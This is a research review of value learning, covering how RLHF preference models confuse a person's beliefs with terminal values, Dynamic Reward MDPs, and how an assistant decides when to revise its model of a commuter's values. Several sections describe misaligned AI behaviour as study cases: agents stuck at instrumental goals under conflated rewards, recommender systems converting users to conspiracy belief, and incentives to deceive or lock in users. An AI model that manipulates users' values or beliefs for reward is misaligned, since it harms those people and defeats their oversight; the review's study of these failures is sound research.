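A person can report things that her choices can't show. The commuter might say that the bus turned out to be quicker than she thought, that she can't stand the crush any more, or that she walks to the bus stop out of habit. Her answer might distinguish between these explanations when a record of her trips couldn't separate them all. People's ratings of their values also seem to have some connection with what they do. In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, an increase in the importance someone gave to conservation or openness predicted behaviour that expresses those values, beyond what their initial importance predicted.

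People can be sincere and still describe themselves inaccurately. Keswani and colleagues asked everyone who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced their decisions, and compared the answers with the weights inferred from their choices. The gap was largest among the people whose choices were most consistent. They relied on only a few features but reported that several others had mattered too. The difference between groups was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared how people ranked the features or described their strategy in their own words. Even so, people can choose consistently without knowing what drives their choices. If someone can't accurately say what she is weighing now, her explanation of why she weighs it differently from last year deserves even more caution.

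Even an accurate report can fail to show whether a preference change is intrinsic or instrumental. The London commuter said he preferred his walk to the Circle Line, but not whether his tastes had changed. Importance ratings have the same weakness. In the Italian study, people whose income had fallen since the start of the pandemic were more likely to give conservation values, which include security, a higher rating than before. Someone with less money has more to gain from a secure job, so she may rate security higher for that reason, even if she doesn't value it more for its own sake.

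More specific questions would reduce this problem. Instead of asking how important security is, an interviewer could ask how much pay someone would give up for a permanent contract if her savings and her chances of finding other work were the same as in 2019. That may be hard to imagine, especially for someone who has just lost her savings, but her answer would at least concern how much she values security itself. The interviewer could also ask how likely she thinks she is to lose her job, since a change in that belief could by itself explain a higher rating of security.

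## How reward-learning methods handle beliefs about means

An interviewer can ask the commuter how fast she thinks the bus is, as well as how much she minds crowds. Most value-learning methods don't include questions about beliefs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, a person watches two short clips of behaviour, such as a robot moving around a room, and picks the one she prefers. The learner fits a reward function that would explain many such choices, and its designers then train an AI system to maximise that reward. This method identifies her terminal values only if the learner makes the right assumption about why she picks a clip, since she may like either what happens in it or where it seems to be heading.

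### Three models of a comparison

The usual models give each clip a score, and the chance that she picks clip h over clip h′ depends on the difference:

P(h over h′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of h − score of h′))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance. The models disagree about what the score is. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three of them, for a clip that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T after T actions:

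partial return = Σ r(s_t, a_t)

cumulative advantage = Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)]

bootstrapped return = Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

Each sum runs over the T actions in the clip. As before, r is the reward function and V is the value function. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

Partial return, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, counts only the reward inside the clip. Knox and colleagues later proposed cumulative advantage, which compares each action with the best one available, so a flawless clip scores zero and each mistake lowers the score. Marklund and Van Roy argue for bootstrapped return, which adds to the partial return the future reward the person expects from the point where the clip ends.

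In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. Suppose the grid is a single row of ten cells. The robot starts in cell 2, the treasure is in cell 10 and is worth 20 points, and each step loses 1 point. Clip A shows the robot moving one step left, to the edge of the grid. Clip B shows it moving two steps right. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end should prefer B, but someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, should prefer A.

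| Score | Clip A | Clip B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return, whatever she believes | −1 | −2 | A |
| Cumulative advantage, if she thinks left is a dead end | −2 | 0 | B |
| Cumulative advantage, if she thinks the grid wraps around | 0 | −4 | A |
| Bootstrapped return, if she thinks left is a dead end | −1 + 11 = 10 | −2 + 14 = 12 | B |
| Bootstrapped return, if she thinks the grid wraps around | −1 + 19 = 18 | −2 + 16 = 14 | A |

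Partial return wrongly predicts the choice of anyone who knows the left edge is a dead end, because it penalises B for taking an extra step and gives no credit for progress. The other two models predict the same choices as each other here, but they lead a learner to different conclusions about what the person wants.

Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around, but she thinks it does and chooses A. A learner that uses cumulative advantage computes Q and V from the real grid, on the assumption that she does too. It can explain her choice only by placing a reward at the left edge, so it will send the robot there. A learner that uses bootstrapped return treats V as her own estimate of the future, which may be wrong. It can give the left edge a high value and leave the reward at the treasure.

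The learner can tell the two apart because V counts only for the state where a clip ends, while r counts for every state the robot acts in along the way. Suppose two clips both start in cell 2 and end in cell 3 after three steps, one going 2, 1, 2, 3 and the other 2, 3, 2, 3. Their step penalties and expected futures are the same. If she only wants the treasure, she is indifferent between them, even if she believes in the wraparound. If she likes the left edge for its own sake, she picks the first clip. The commuter's choice between trips X and Y is similar. Both trips end with her at work, so whatever she expects to happen afterwards cancels out.

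### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that bootstrapped return can separate goals from beliefs in general, given two axioms.

The first axiom is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over whole futures. Offered two lotteries over endless futures, she prefers the one with the higher expected total reward. (Endless totals can be infinite, so the comparison uses discounted totals and lets the discounting shrink towards nothing.)

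Under the second axiom, a person comparing clips imagines that life after a clip continues according to some policy π and some transition probabilities P. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the lottery whose possible futures begin with that clip.

The theorem shows that some pair of functions, r and V, reproduces all her preferences between clips through bootstrapped return, and that in any such pair, r also expresses her preferences over whole futures. Neither axiom requires π or P to be correct, so the learner can find the right reward function for a person whose beliefs are false.

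This is compatible with the result of Cao and colleagues that any value function fits a person's observed behaviour, because in their setting the observer sees only which actions she takes. Here she also judges outcomes, including clips that stop at places she would never have chosen, and Marklund and Van Roy stress that their result relies on this. This is a good reason to observe what people do and also ask them to compare finished episodes.

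The theorem has several limits, and some of them matter a great deal after a disruption:

- It assumes that the learner knows her preference between every pair of clips, which takes unlimited data.
- She has a fixed picture of how the world works while she compares clips. A commuter who watches a clip of the bus arriving in 38 minutes may learn from the clip itself. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to a person who updates her beliefs as she watches, but they don't do so.
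- She must think that each clip has only a temporary effect on the future, which is a poor description of a serious injury.
- Her rewards must depend on states that the learner can observe. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, points out that a person may be thinking in terms of different states from the learner's.

The last limit is easy to run into. If the commuter avoids a crowded trip for fear of infection, a learner whose states leave out infection will again wrongly infer a dislike of crowds.

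A learner must also handle people who don't choose the way it assumes. Marklund and Van Roy work out whether each type of learner would recover a suitable reward function from unlimited data. For people who choose by cumulative advantage, Marklund and Van Roy assume that the learner knows how the environment really works.

| How the person really chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
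|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Bootstrapped return does well partly because it includes partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere. The third row shows a weakness, though. It describes someone who judges the decision and ignores the result. If she sees a robot at the left edge try to move left and go nowhere, she approves because she thinks moving left was the right decision. All three learners would conclude that moving left at the edge is rewarding in itself.

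In a simulation accompanying the theorem, two people want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, but only one of them thinks the grid wraps around. They compare clips of three states each, and the learner recovers the same reward function from both people's comparisons. It takes about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the two clips in each pair end in different places. Learning is slower when differences in V are larger, and faster when both clips in a pair end in the same place, because V then cancels.

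These simulated people choose by exactly the rule the learner assumes, so the simulation can't show whether real people do. 15,000 answers about a grid with 25 cells is also a lot to ask of someone. Comparisons with a shared ending look much more practical for a commuter who has time for a dozen questions.

### When a learner mistakes value for reward

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues ask what happens if people choose by bootstrapped return while the learner makes the usual assumption of partial return. Its learned reward function r̂ may then contain some of the value function, which they call conflation. Formally, r̂ conflates r and V if

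c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

for some positive number c, some constant k, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers c and k only stretch and shift the scale. The degree of conflation is β, and at β = 1 the learner has learned the value function and nothing else. V here is the value function of someone who acts optimally.

One of their theorems shows that a standard method can end up at β = 1. Suppose every comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states together. The reward in the starting state is the same for both clips, so her choice depends only on V in the two states reached. The learner has no V in its model, so it attributes the whole difference between the clips to the reward in those states. With unlimited data, r̂ is V plus a constant. With longer clips, the learner learns a mixture of reward and value.

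To show how harmful this can be, they use an environment with three states.

| State | Reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | reaches the terminal goal | remains |
| Terminal goal | M | returns to the common state | returns to the common state |

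Let M be 20 and ε be 1 in 100. The aligned policy is to always move. An agent that follows it spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step forever, the lowest possible average.

Now suppose the learner has mistaken value for reward. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 18.6 and the terminal goal about 19.8. These values are close because the instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 18.6 per step under the learned reward function, while the aligned policy earns (18.6 + 19.8) / 102, or about 0.38. An agent trained on this function will therefore stop at the instrumental goal and average −1 under the person's true reward function.

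With these numbers, the agent stops at the instrumental goal even with much less conflation, as long as β is above about 0.06. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the agent also stops there if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Rewarding progress isn't always harmful. With the potentials of Ng, Harada and Russell, an agent that leaves a state loses the points it got for entering, so it can't gain by waiting there. A reward function that includes V rewards the agent again for every step it waits.

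Conflation is dangerous in the three-state example because the agent can't return often to the states that people really want, and can remain in a state that is useful only as a step towards them. Something similar happened in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key, but the agent stayed at the top rung.

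Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI that has learned to value that first minute of resistance for its own sake might repeat the one-minute exercise forever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

The evidence from the game is only suggestive, and the therapist example is hypothetical. Marklund and colleagues accept that a reward function learned in practice is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V, and their theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state environment. The mechanism behind the theorems is more general, since people do care about what is likely to happen after a clip ends.

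### How a change of belief becomes a change of reward

The value function depends on beliefs, so a learner that has treated it as the reward function will interpret a change of belief as a change of terminal values. For example, the learner might ask the commuter to compare two clips of her walking from home, one to the bus stop and one to the station, and assume that she cares only about the rewards shown in the clips.

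| | Value of the bus stop | Value of the station | Learned reward of the stop, relative to the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | −55 | −50 | −5 |
| After, under explanation A | −48 | −50 | +2 |
| After, under explanation B | −61 | −62 | +1 |

Under explanation A, the learner raises the reward for standing at the bus stop by 7 points relative to standing at the station, although only her belief about the bus has changed. Under explanation B, her terminal values have changed, but the learner attributes the change to bus stops and stations rather than to crowds. Either way, the learner can't predict what she would choose on a route she has never taken.

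A learner that uses bootstrapped return can do better. Under explanation A only V has changed, and under B the reward per unit of crowding has changed too. But the alignment theorem assumes that one r and one V produced all the answers. If the designers pool her answers from before and after the strike, no single V fits them, and the learner may distort r to compensate. It would be more sensible to fit a separate V to each period and check whether one r can still explain both.

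They could also rely on comparisons between complete trips. If the commuter had been shown a 38-minute bus ride and a 30-minute train ride before the strike, she would already have picked the bus, which scores −48 against the train's −50. Under explanation A, she would give the same answer after the strike, so the learner would have no reason to revise its estimate of her terminal values. This only works if she judges the bus ride as shown rather than the 45-minute ride she expects.

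### Inferring beliefs and values together

A learner can also treat a person's beliefs as unknown and estimate them along with her values. Evans and colleagues, whose walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café, did this a decade ago. Their model describes her by her utilities, her beliefs about which restaurants are open, how strongly she favours immediate rewards, whether she foresees her own temptations, and how random her choices are. For each combination θ of these, it calculates how probable the observed walk would be. Bayes' rule then gives

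P(θ given the walk) ∝ P(the walk given θ) × P(θ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(θ) is how plausible the combination was before anyone saw the walk.

The model's explanations each pair a belief with a preference. If the walker strongly believed that the closed noodle shop was open, the model infers that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of whether she likes them.

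The commuter's case shows how much such a calculation depends on the prior. Suppose the learner is given her old values and beliefs and assigns prior probabilities to three possibilities after the strike: 60 percent that she learned the bus is fast, 10 percent that she came to mind crowds more, and 30 percent that neither happened. It uses the logistic formula above, with the utilities of the two trips as scores. She then takes the bus, and later picks X over Y.

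| | At first | After she takes the bus | After she also picks X |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learned that the bus is fast | 60% | 88% | 47% |
| She minds crowds more | 10% | 12% | 53% |
| Neither | 30% | under 1% | under 1% |

Taking the bus practically rules out the third possibility but hardly affects the balance between the first two. Learning was six times as probable as a change in values at the start and is about seven times as probable now, almost entirely because of the learner's starting assumptions. The choice between guaranteed trips shifts that balance much more. Joint inference therefore still needs informative choices, but it requires the designers to state their assumptions and shows how uncertain the answer is.

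Evans and colleagues compared their model with people who looked at drawings of the walks. In the first experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker had accurate information rated possible explanations. They gave the highest ratings to temptation or avoiding temptation. In the second, 31 people explained one walk and 40 another in their own words, without knowing whether the walker was well informed. They gave false beliefs and simple preferences as explanations more often than temptation, and the model's three highest-ranked explanations were the same as theirs.

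In the third experiment, 50 participants saw someone go to a doughnut shop twice and to the vegetarian café once. Of these, 54 percent thought she preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 59 percent. The figures are close but measure different things, and the 54 percent has a reported margin of 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split.

More importantly, the judges were guessing about a character in a drawing, who had no true preferences to check their guesses against. The experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble those people make about others, but not that either are right about a real person's values. Evans and colleagues list better standards than human judgement as a priority for later work.

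Later researchers have extended the idea. Reddy and colleagues (2018) estimated how a person misunderstands the effects of her actions, and Gong and Zhang (2020) inferred a reward function together with her mistaken beliefs about the environment.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI system did and has to guess the rest. Her rating is the average value she gives to the full sequences of events she considers possible, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. If the learner knows those probabilities, it can infer her values from her ratings, except where two sets of values would produce all the same ratings. This is a mathematical result, and the remaining difficulty is finding out what she believes.

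Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a system to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. This avoids having to choose a model of human behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, the system inferred rewards from even very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

This approach is attractive when there are training examples whose true rewards are known, but nobody knows the true rewards for human values. It also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the examples. A strike or a lockdown is likely to break that requirement because it changes the link between what people value and what they do.

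### A person who is still learning

The methods above mostly treat a person's beliefs as fixed, even when they allow for false beliefs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study someone who is still learning which actions she likes. The observer sees her actions but not the reward she sees after each one. All their results are theorems or conjectures, and they depend on how the person learns.

One version assumes only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average regret per step shrinks to zero over time. Regret is the reward she has missed by not taking the best action from the start. An observer can then identify good actions simply by predicting that she most likes whatever she did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on that prediction has a total regret at most 1 greater than hers.

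But the observer can't in general find out how much she likes the other actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a person who takes the same action every day. She has no regret whether she likes only that action or likes them all equally. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so any guess will be wrong about one of them, and the observer's total error grows in proportion to time. For example, someone observing a commuter who always takes the bus would know to book the bus for her tomorrow, but wouldn't know what to book if the bus stopped running.

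In the other version, her choices gradually settle into the logistic rule, so she still takes worse actions sometimes. How often she does so reveals how much worse she thinks they are. With two routes, the observer's estimate is

R(bus) − R(train) = ln(bus trips / train trips)

where R is the reward and ln is the natural logarithm. If she ends up taking the bus on 73 percent of days, the bus is about one point better for her. Suppose, though, that she took the train on each of the first 50 days, before she knew about the bus. After 100 more days she has made 73 bus trips and 77 train trips, and the estimate is −0.05, slightly in favour of the train. After 1,000 more days it is about 0.83.

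Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method's average error goes to zero if she learns fast enough and keeps taking every action. Their guarantee is weak when she takes some action very rarely, and they conjecture, but don't prove, that it extends to two other measures of error. They also concede that the logistic rule is hard for people to follow exactly, since doing so requires estimating every reward correctly.

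Two features of this work limit its use after a disruption. First, when actions have effects over several steps, the guarantee is for Q and not for the reward function, so the observer still has to separate what the commuter values from the consequences she expects. Second, the model assumes that the true reward function never changes. An observer who relied on it would treat every lasting change in the commuter's behaviour as learning, including one caused by a new dislike of crowds. After a short strike, this mistake seems safer than the opposite one, which is made by a learner that has absorbed the value function.

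### Tests on people

Human data supports the premise that people's beliefs affect the answers they give in RLHF. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A person who expects the car to drive well may prefer a clip of it on the cliff road, while a person who expects it to make mistakes may prefer a clip of it on the longer road, even if both want only a quick and safe arrival.

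Their model is a version of cumulative advantage in which Q and V depend on how well a person expects the AI system to act, instead of assuming that it acts perfectly. In their human study, they primed people to hold different beliefs about the system's abilities, and people's preferences changed by a statistically significant amount. The priming gave no one a reason to change what they valued for its own sake. The study therefore deliberately caused a small instrumental change, which a learner based on partial return would have recorded as a change in the reward function.

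Dandekar and colleagues recommend bringing people's beliefs closer to what the system can do. They prove a bound on how much a mismatch can reduce performance, and in simulations the best results usually came from beliefs close to their theoretical ideal. This could help designers who want better training data, but it wouldn't help an observer decide what had already changed in someone after a strike.

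Another option is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests ways to bring people's choices closer to the model that a learner assumes, whether that model is based on partial return or regret (the negative of cumulative advantage). Such training might make comparisons easier to interpret, but a person who has just lived through a disaster made most of her relevant choices without it.

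*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The project improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent, and Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published real-world use of the method. But a system can recommend better routes without distinguishing people who avoided a street because they disliked it from people who avoided it because they wrongly thought it was slow.

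A disruption could in principle help here, because it shows how the same people act when their options change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives algorithms for choosing which environments to observe someone in, with guarantees on how much data the algorithms need. But researchers don't select a strike for how informative it will be, and the guarantees apply to a person whose reward function stays the same.

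None of these studies tested a method on people before and after a real strike, illness, disaster or lockdown. The London commuters would have been suitable subjects. Researchers could have applied a reward-learning method to their card records from before and after the strike to estimate whether each person's beliefs about journey times or dislike of crowds had changed. They could then have checked those estimates against the same people's choices between guaranteed trips before and after the strike.

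## When a value learner should revise its model of terminal values

A value learner often has to act before it knows why someone's choices changed. After the strike, the commuter asks her AI assistant to book a trip. The assistant can keep its estimate of how much she minds crowds at w = 5 or raise it to w = 8. Either choice could be wrong, and one mistake would be worse for her than the other.

### The cost of each mistake

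Suppose the assistant has to choose for her between two guaranteed trips, X (42 minutes, crowding of 1) and Y (30 minutes, crowding of 3).

| | Assistant keeps w at 5 and books Y | Assistant raises w to 8 and books X |
|---|---|---|
| Only her beliefs changed, so w is still 5 | −45, no loss | −47, a loss of 2 |
| Her values changed, so w is now 8 | −54, a loss of 4 | −50, no loss |

Let p be the probability that her values changed. She loses 4p on average if the assistant keeps the old estimate, and 2(1 − p) if it revises it. Revising is better when 4p is greater than 2(1 − p), that is, when p is above one-third. So the assistant should sometimes act on a change in values that it thinks probably didn't happen, because missing a real change harms her twice as much as acting on a false one.

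The learner that inferred beliefs and values together estimated p at 12 percent after it saw her take the bus. At that point it should still book Y, with an average loss of 0.48 minutes. After she also picked X over Y, its estimate of p rose to 53 percent, and it should book X.

The one-third threshold is specific to these two trips. Her utility changes in proportion to w, so the assistant can use its average estimate of w, 5 + 3p, and book whichever trip then looks better. X and Y tie when w is 6, which is the average when p is one-third. For two trips that tie at 7, the threshold would be two-thirds. The assistant can therefore keep both possibilities open and weigh them again for each trip, without deciding once and for all whether to revise its model.

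Comparing a loss of 2 with a loss of 4 assumes that a minute matters as much to her after the change as before. But the rise in w could also mean that crowding matters as much as it did and each minute matters only five-eighths as much. The loss from missing the change would then be 4 × 5/8 = 2.5 of her old minutes, and the threshold would rise to 44 percent. Her choices between trips can't show which description is right, since she trades time against crowding at the same rate in both.

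### What a question is worth

The assistant could also ask her. A question that settled the matter would save her, on average, the smaller of 4p and 2(1 − p) minutes. This saving is largest at the threshold, at about 1.3 minutes, and falls to zero as the assistant becomes certain either way.

If answering takes her a minute, the question is worth asking for a single booking only when p is between 25 and 50 percent. If the answer will guide 20 similar bookings, the question is worth asking whenever p is between about 1 and 97 percent. An assistant that will work for someone for years should therefore ask early, even when it is fairly confident.

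But one answer is rarely conclusive, because people's answers vary even when nothing has happened to them. Suppose she gives the answer that doesn't fit her values 20 percent of the time. The value of asking then falls from 1.3 minutes to 0.8 when p is one-third, and from 0.48 minutes to 0.03 when p is 12 percent. In the second case, an unexpected answer would raise p only to about 35 percent, barely over the threshold, so it would hardly matter which trip the assistant then booked. When p is that low, the assistant should ask several questions or none.

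### When the new belief is false

If her beliefs changed but her terminal values did not, the assistant also has to consider whether the new belief is true. Suppose, as in the reversal test, that the ordinary bus takes 45 minutes, not the 38 she believes. An assistant that copies her choice then leaves her 5 worse off every time, because the bus is worth −55 to her and the train −50.

| What the assistant does | Her belief changed and is false | Her values changed |
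|---|---|---|
| Books the bus, as she has been doing | loses 5 | no loss |
| Books the train without asking | no loss | loses 1 |
| Tells her the bus takes 45 minutes and lets her choose | no loss | no loss |

Telling her the facts about the bus and the train is the best policy because she will then go back to the train only if she was misinformed. If she avoids the train because she now dislikes crowds, the assistant has no factual error to correct.

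The assistant could itself be wrong, since it may have only a timetable, while she has ridden the bus. If it talks her out of a bus that really takes 38 minutes, she loses 2 minutes. So it would be better to show her where the 45-minute figure comes from than to state it as fact, especially if she tends to take the assistant's word for things.

### Dynamic Reward MDPs

So far, w has been a fact that the assistant doesn't know. If w has really risen, the commuter would judge the same booking differently before and after the strike, so even an assistant that knows w must still decide which judgment to use. Carroll and colleagues designed their framework for this problem.

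The usual model in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. A Dynamic Reward MDP has five parts:

- S, the set of external states, such as being at the station
- Θ, the set of cognitive states the person could be in
- A, the set of actions the AI system can take
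- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to external state s′ and cognitive state θ′, starting from s and θ
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that the person assigns to a step when her cognitive state is θ

The system's own actions can change θ, and a person in one cognitive state can evaluate steps that happen while she is in another. For example, the commuter in January can have a view about which trips the assistant should book for her in March.

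Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. The choice between X and Y is ambiguous because Y is better when w is 5 and X is better when w is 8.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. In that natural state, he gives −100 to being shown conspiracy theories and 10 to being left alone. Once influenced, he gives 100 to being shown them and −100 to being left alone. Suppose the system adds up the rewards that Bob gives at each moment:

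| Number of steps | Always does nothing | Always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

When the system plans three or more steps ahead, it gets the highest total by converting Bob against his original wishes. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they count each click according to what the user wants at the time. Planning only one or two steps ahead would protect Bob, but it doesn't work in general. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a short-sighted system is more likely to use it.

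Designers could instead fix the reward function at the start and ignore later changes. That protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, the reward-maximizing policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because by then Bob will say he wants to stay as he is.

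A fixed reward function can even lead a system to change the person. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every step at −10.

They compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious one lets the system act only if every reward function the person might have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case this rules out every action, and it would stop the commuter's assistant from making many bookings that she would dislike in one state and like in another.

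### Whether a change of belief counts

Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would output if applied to that person now. What counts as a change of reward therefore depends on the method. If the method outputs expected future reward instead of reward, the commuter's discovery about the bus will look like a new reward function.

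They think it would be strange to say that someone's reward function had changed when she has only learned something about the world, and they say much the same about hunger and other passing states. This is the right way to treat explanation A. The commuter before the strike and the commuter after it disagree only about how long the bus takes, which can be timed. If beliefs are part of θ, the case looks normatively ambiguous, because she would have told the assistant to book the train before the strike and tells it to book the bus afterwards.

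Carroll and colleagues caution that designers must still take a normative stance after separating beliefs from preferences. Suppose designers move beliefs out of θ and treat them as part of the external state. If the system gets more reward when the person believes something false and pleasant, it has a reason to deceive her. Designers could prevent this by scoring each step as she would under correct beliefs, but then they must decide which beliefs are correct and when the system may act against her beliefs. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that anyone can fully separate beliefs, biases and moods from preferences in practice.

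Another of their examples shows why the separation matters. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates the nudge −100 while tired and 100 once she is energised. These are the same numbers as Bob's, so no rule that uses only the numbers can recommend nudging Diana and leaving Bob alone, which is what many people would want.

Knowing Bob's beliefs would help with his case, though Carroll and colleagues don't make this argument. If he wants more conspiracy theories because he thinks they are true, scoring his choices under correct beliefs removes much of the reason to count his 100. Diana may have no false beliefs in either state, so her case remains unresolved. An apparent conflict between two sets of values can therefore be partly a factual mistake, and it makes sense to check for one first.

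### How quickly learners recover from a change

Even if designers agree that the new values should count, the learner still has to identify them, and its old data can make that harder. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with simulated people whose preferences change once, abruptly, partway through a series of up to 50 comparisons. The study compared two active learning methods, which use the answers so far to pick the question likely to be most informative, with a method that asks random questions.

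Each simulated person had a weight for each feature of the options, like the commuter's w. After the change, some kept only their most important feature, some kept only one chosen at random, some went from using one feature to using all of them, and some got entirely new weights. The researchers tested each learner on 1,000 comparisons it had not seen and averaged the results over 50 simulated people in each setting.

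By a rough calculation, a learner that knew a person's old weights perfectly will be right only about half the time, no better than a coin toss, if the new weights are unrelated to the old ones. If the person weighed five features and keeps only the most important one, the learner will still be right roughly 70 percent of the time.

Before the change, both active methods were always more accurate than random questions. Afterwards the results depended on the number of features and on when the change came:

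| Situation | Result after the change |
|---|---|
| 5 features, early change to the most important one | the better active method overtook random questions within 10 comparisons |
| 5 features, entirely new weights | it overtook them within 20 comparisons on average |
| 10 features, change to the most important one after 20 or 30 comparisons | both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse |

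Keswani and colleagues expect active learning to recover eventually in the hard cases, but only after more than 50 comparisons. Recovery would be slow because, after 30 old answers and 10 new ones, three-quarters of the data reflects the person's old preferences, and the learner also uses that data to choose its questions.

In one simulation in *PEARL* (2026), three-quarters of users reverse their preferences over three rounds of training, and the average reward of every method falls sharply until the reversal is complete. *PREFER* (2026) simulates a reader who gradually loses interest in one aspect of reviews and gains interest in another. Both of its learners adapt to the change with a lag. The one that selects evidence with some randomness recovers better, probably because it keeps trying options that score poorly under its old model.

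*SPRInG* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers replaced one person's data with a stranger's for two periods and then switched back, and performance stayed close to that of an undisturbed run throughout. But the test covered 20 users and measured how well a system wrote abstracts in their style. That may depend much less on personal values than choosing trips does.

In all these simulations the programmers changed the preferences themselves, and none included a person who had merely learned something. The simulations therefore show how quickly a learner can catch up with an intrinsic revision, but not whether it can recognise one. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to old answers, which should be easier after a strike than after a gradual change because the date of the strike is known. But if the commuter only learned about the bus, her old answers about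 guaranteed trips are still valid, and a learner that discards them loses its best evidence about w.

### Whose values count after an intrinsic revision

If the assistant has established that w really rose from 5 to 8, it could follow her present values, protect her earlier ones, or first judge how the change came about.

The case for following her present values is that she is the one who has to sit on the train. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, add that an assistant with an outdated model of its user may hold her back. In their mathematical model, a user's values V drift towards the assistant's model of them, M, while the assistant updates M towards V:

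V(t + 1) = V(t) + α × (M(t) − V(t))

M(t + 1) = M(t) + λ × (V(t) − M(t))

Here α is how strongly the assistant influences her and λ is how quickly it learns. The full model also includes social influence, random exploration and learning from the environment. Without those, both values end up at (λ × V + α × M) / (λ + α), where V and M are their starting values. If the commuter starts at 8, the assistant starts at 5, α is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, they meet at 6, and she no longer cares whether she gets X or Y. If λ is 0.4, they meet at 7. The slower learner would therefore undo two-thirds of the change in her values, and its original estimate would then appear nearly right.

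How strong this pull is in real life remains uncertain. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems changed people's views on policy and weakened their belief in conspiracy theories, but those are mostly changes of belief. They also assume in their model that some set of values fits the current environment best and that people do better by moving towards it, so a failure to adapt counts as a loss almost by definition. They say they make no ethical claim, and accept that resisting a social change can be morally necessary.

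A serious problem for this position is that people sometimes know their values will change and ask for help resisting the change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. If the assistant always follows her present values, her first instruction has no effect. Someone who favours present values can reply that Alice may still value her health and be giving in to a passing temptation, so the assistant should wait and ask again. That reply works if she regrets the fast food the next morning. But if she has permanently stopped caring about her health, it amounts to saying that her old instruction no longer applies.

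Protecting earlier values accounts for Alice's instruction. It also seems to remove most of the system's reasons to manipulate people, because changing their values usually can't raise its score, though Derek's career as a poet is an exception. Lock-in is a larger problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging them. Drawing on L. A. Paul, Tomašev and colleagues argue that people often change their values through transformative experiences, and that an assistant tied to their current values might steer them away from those experiences.

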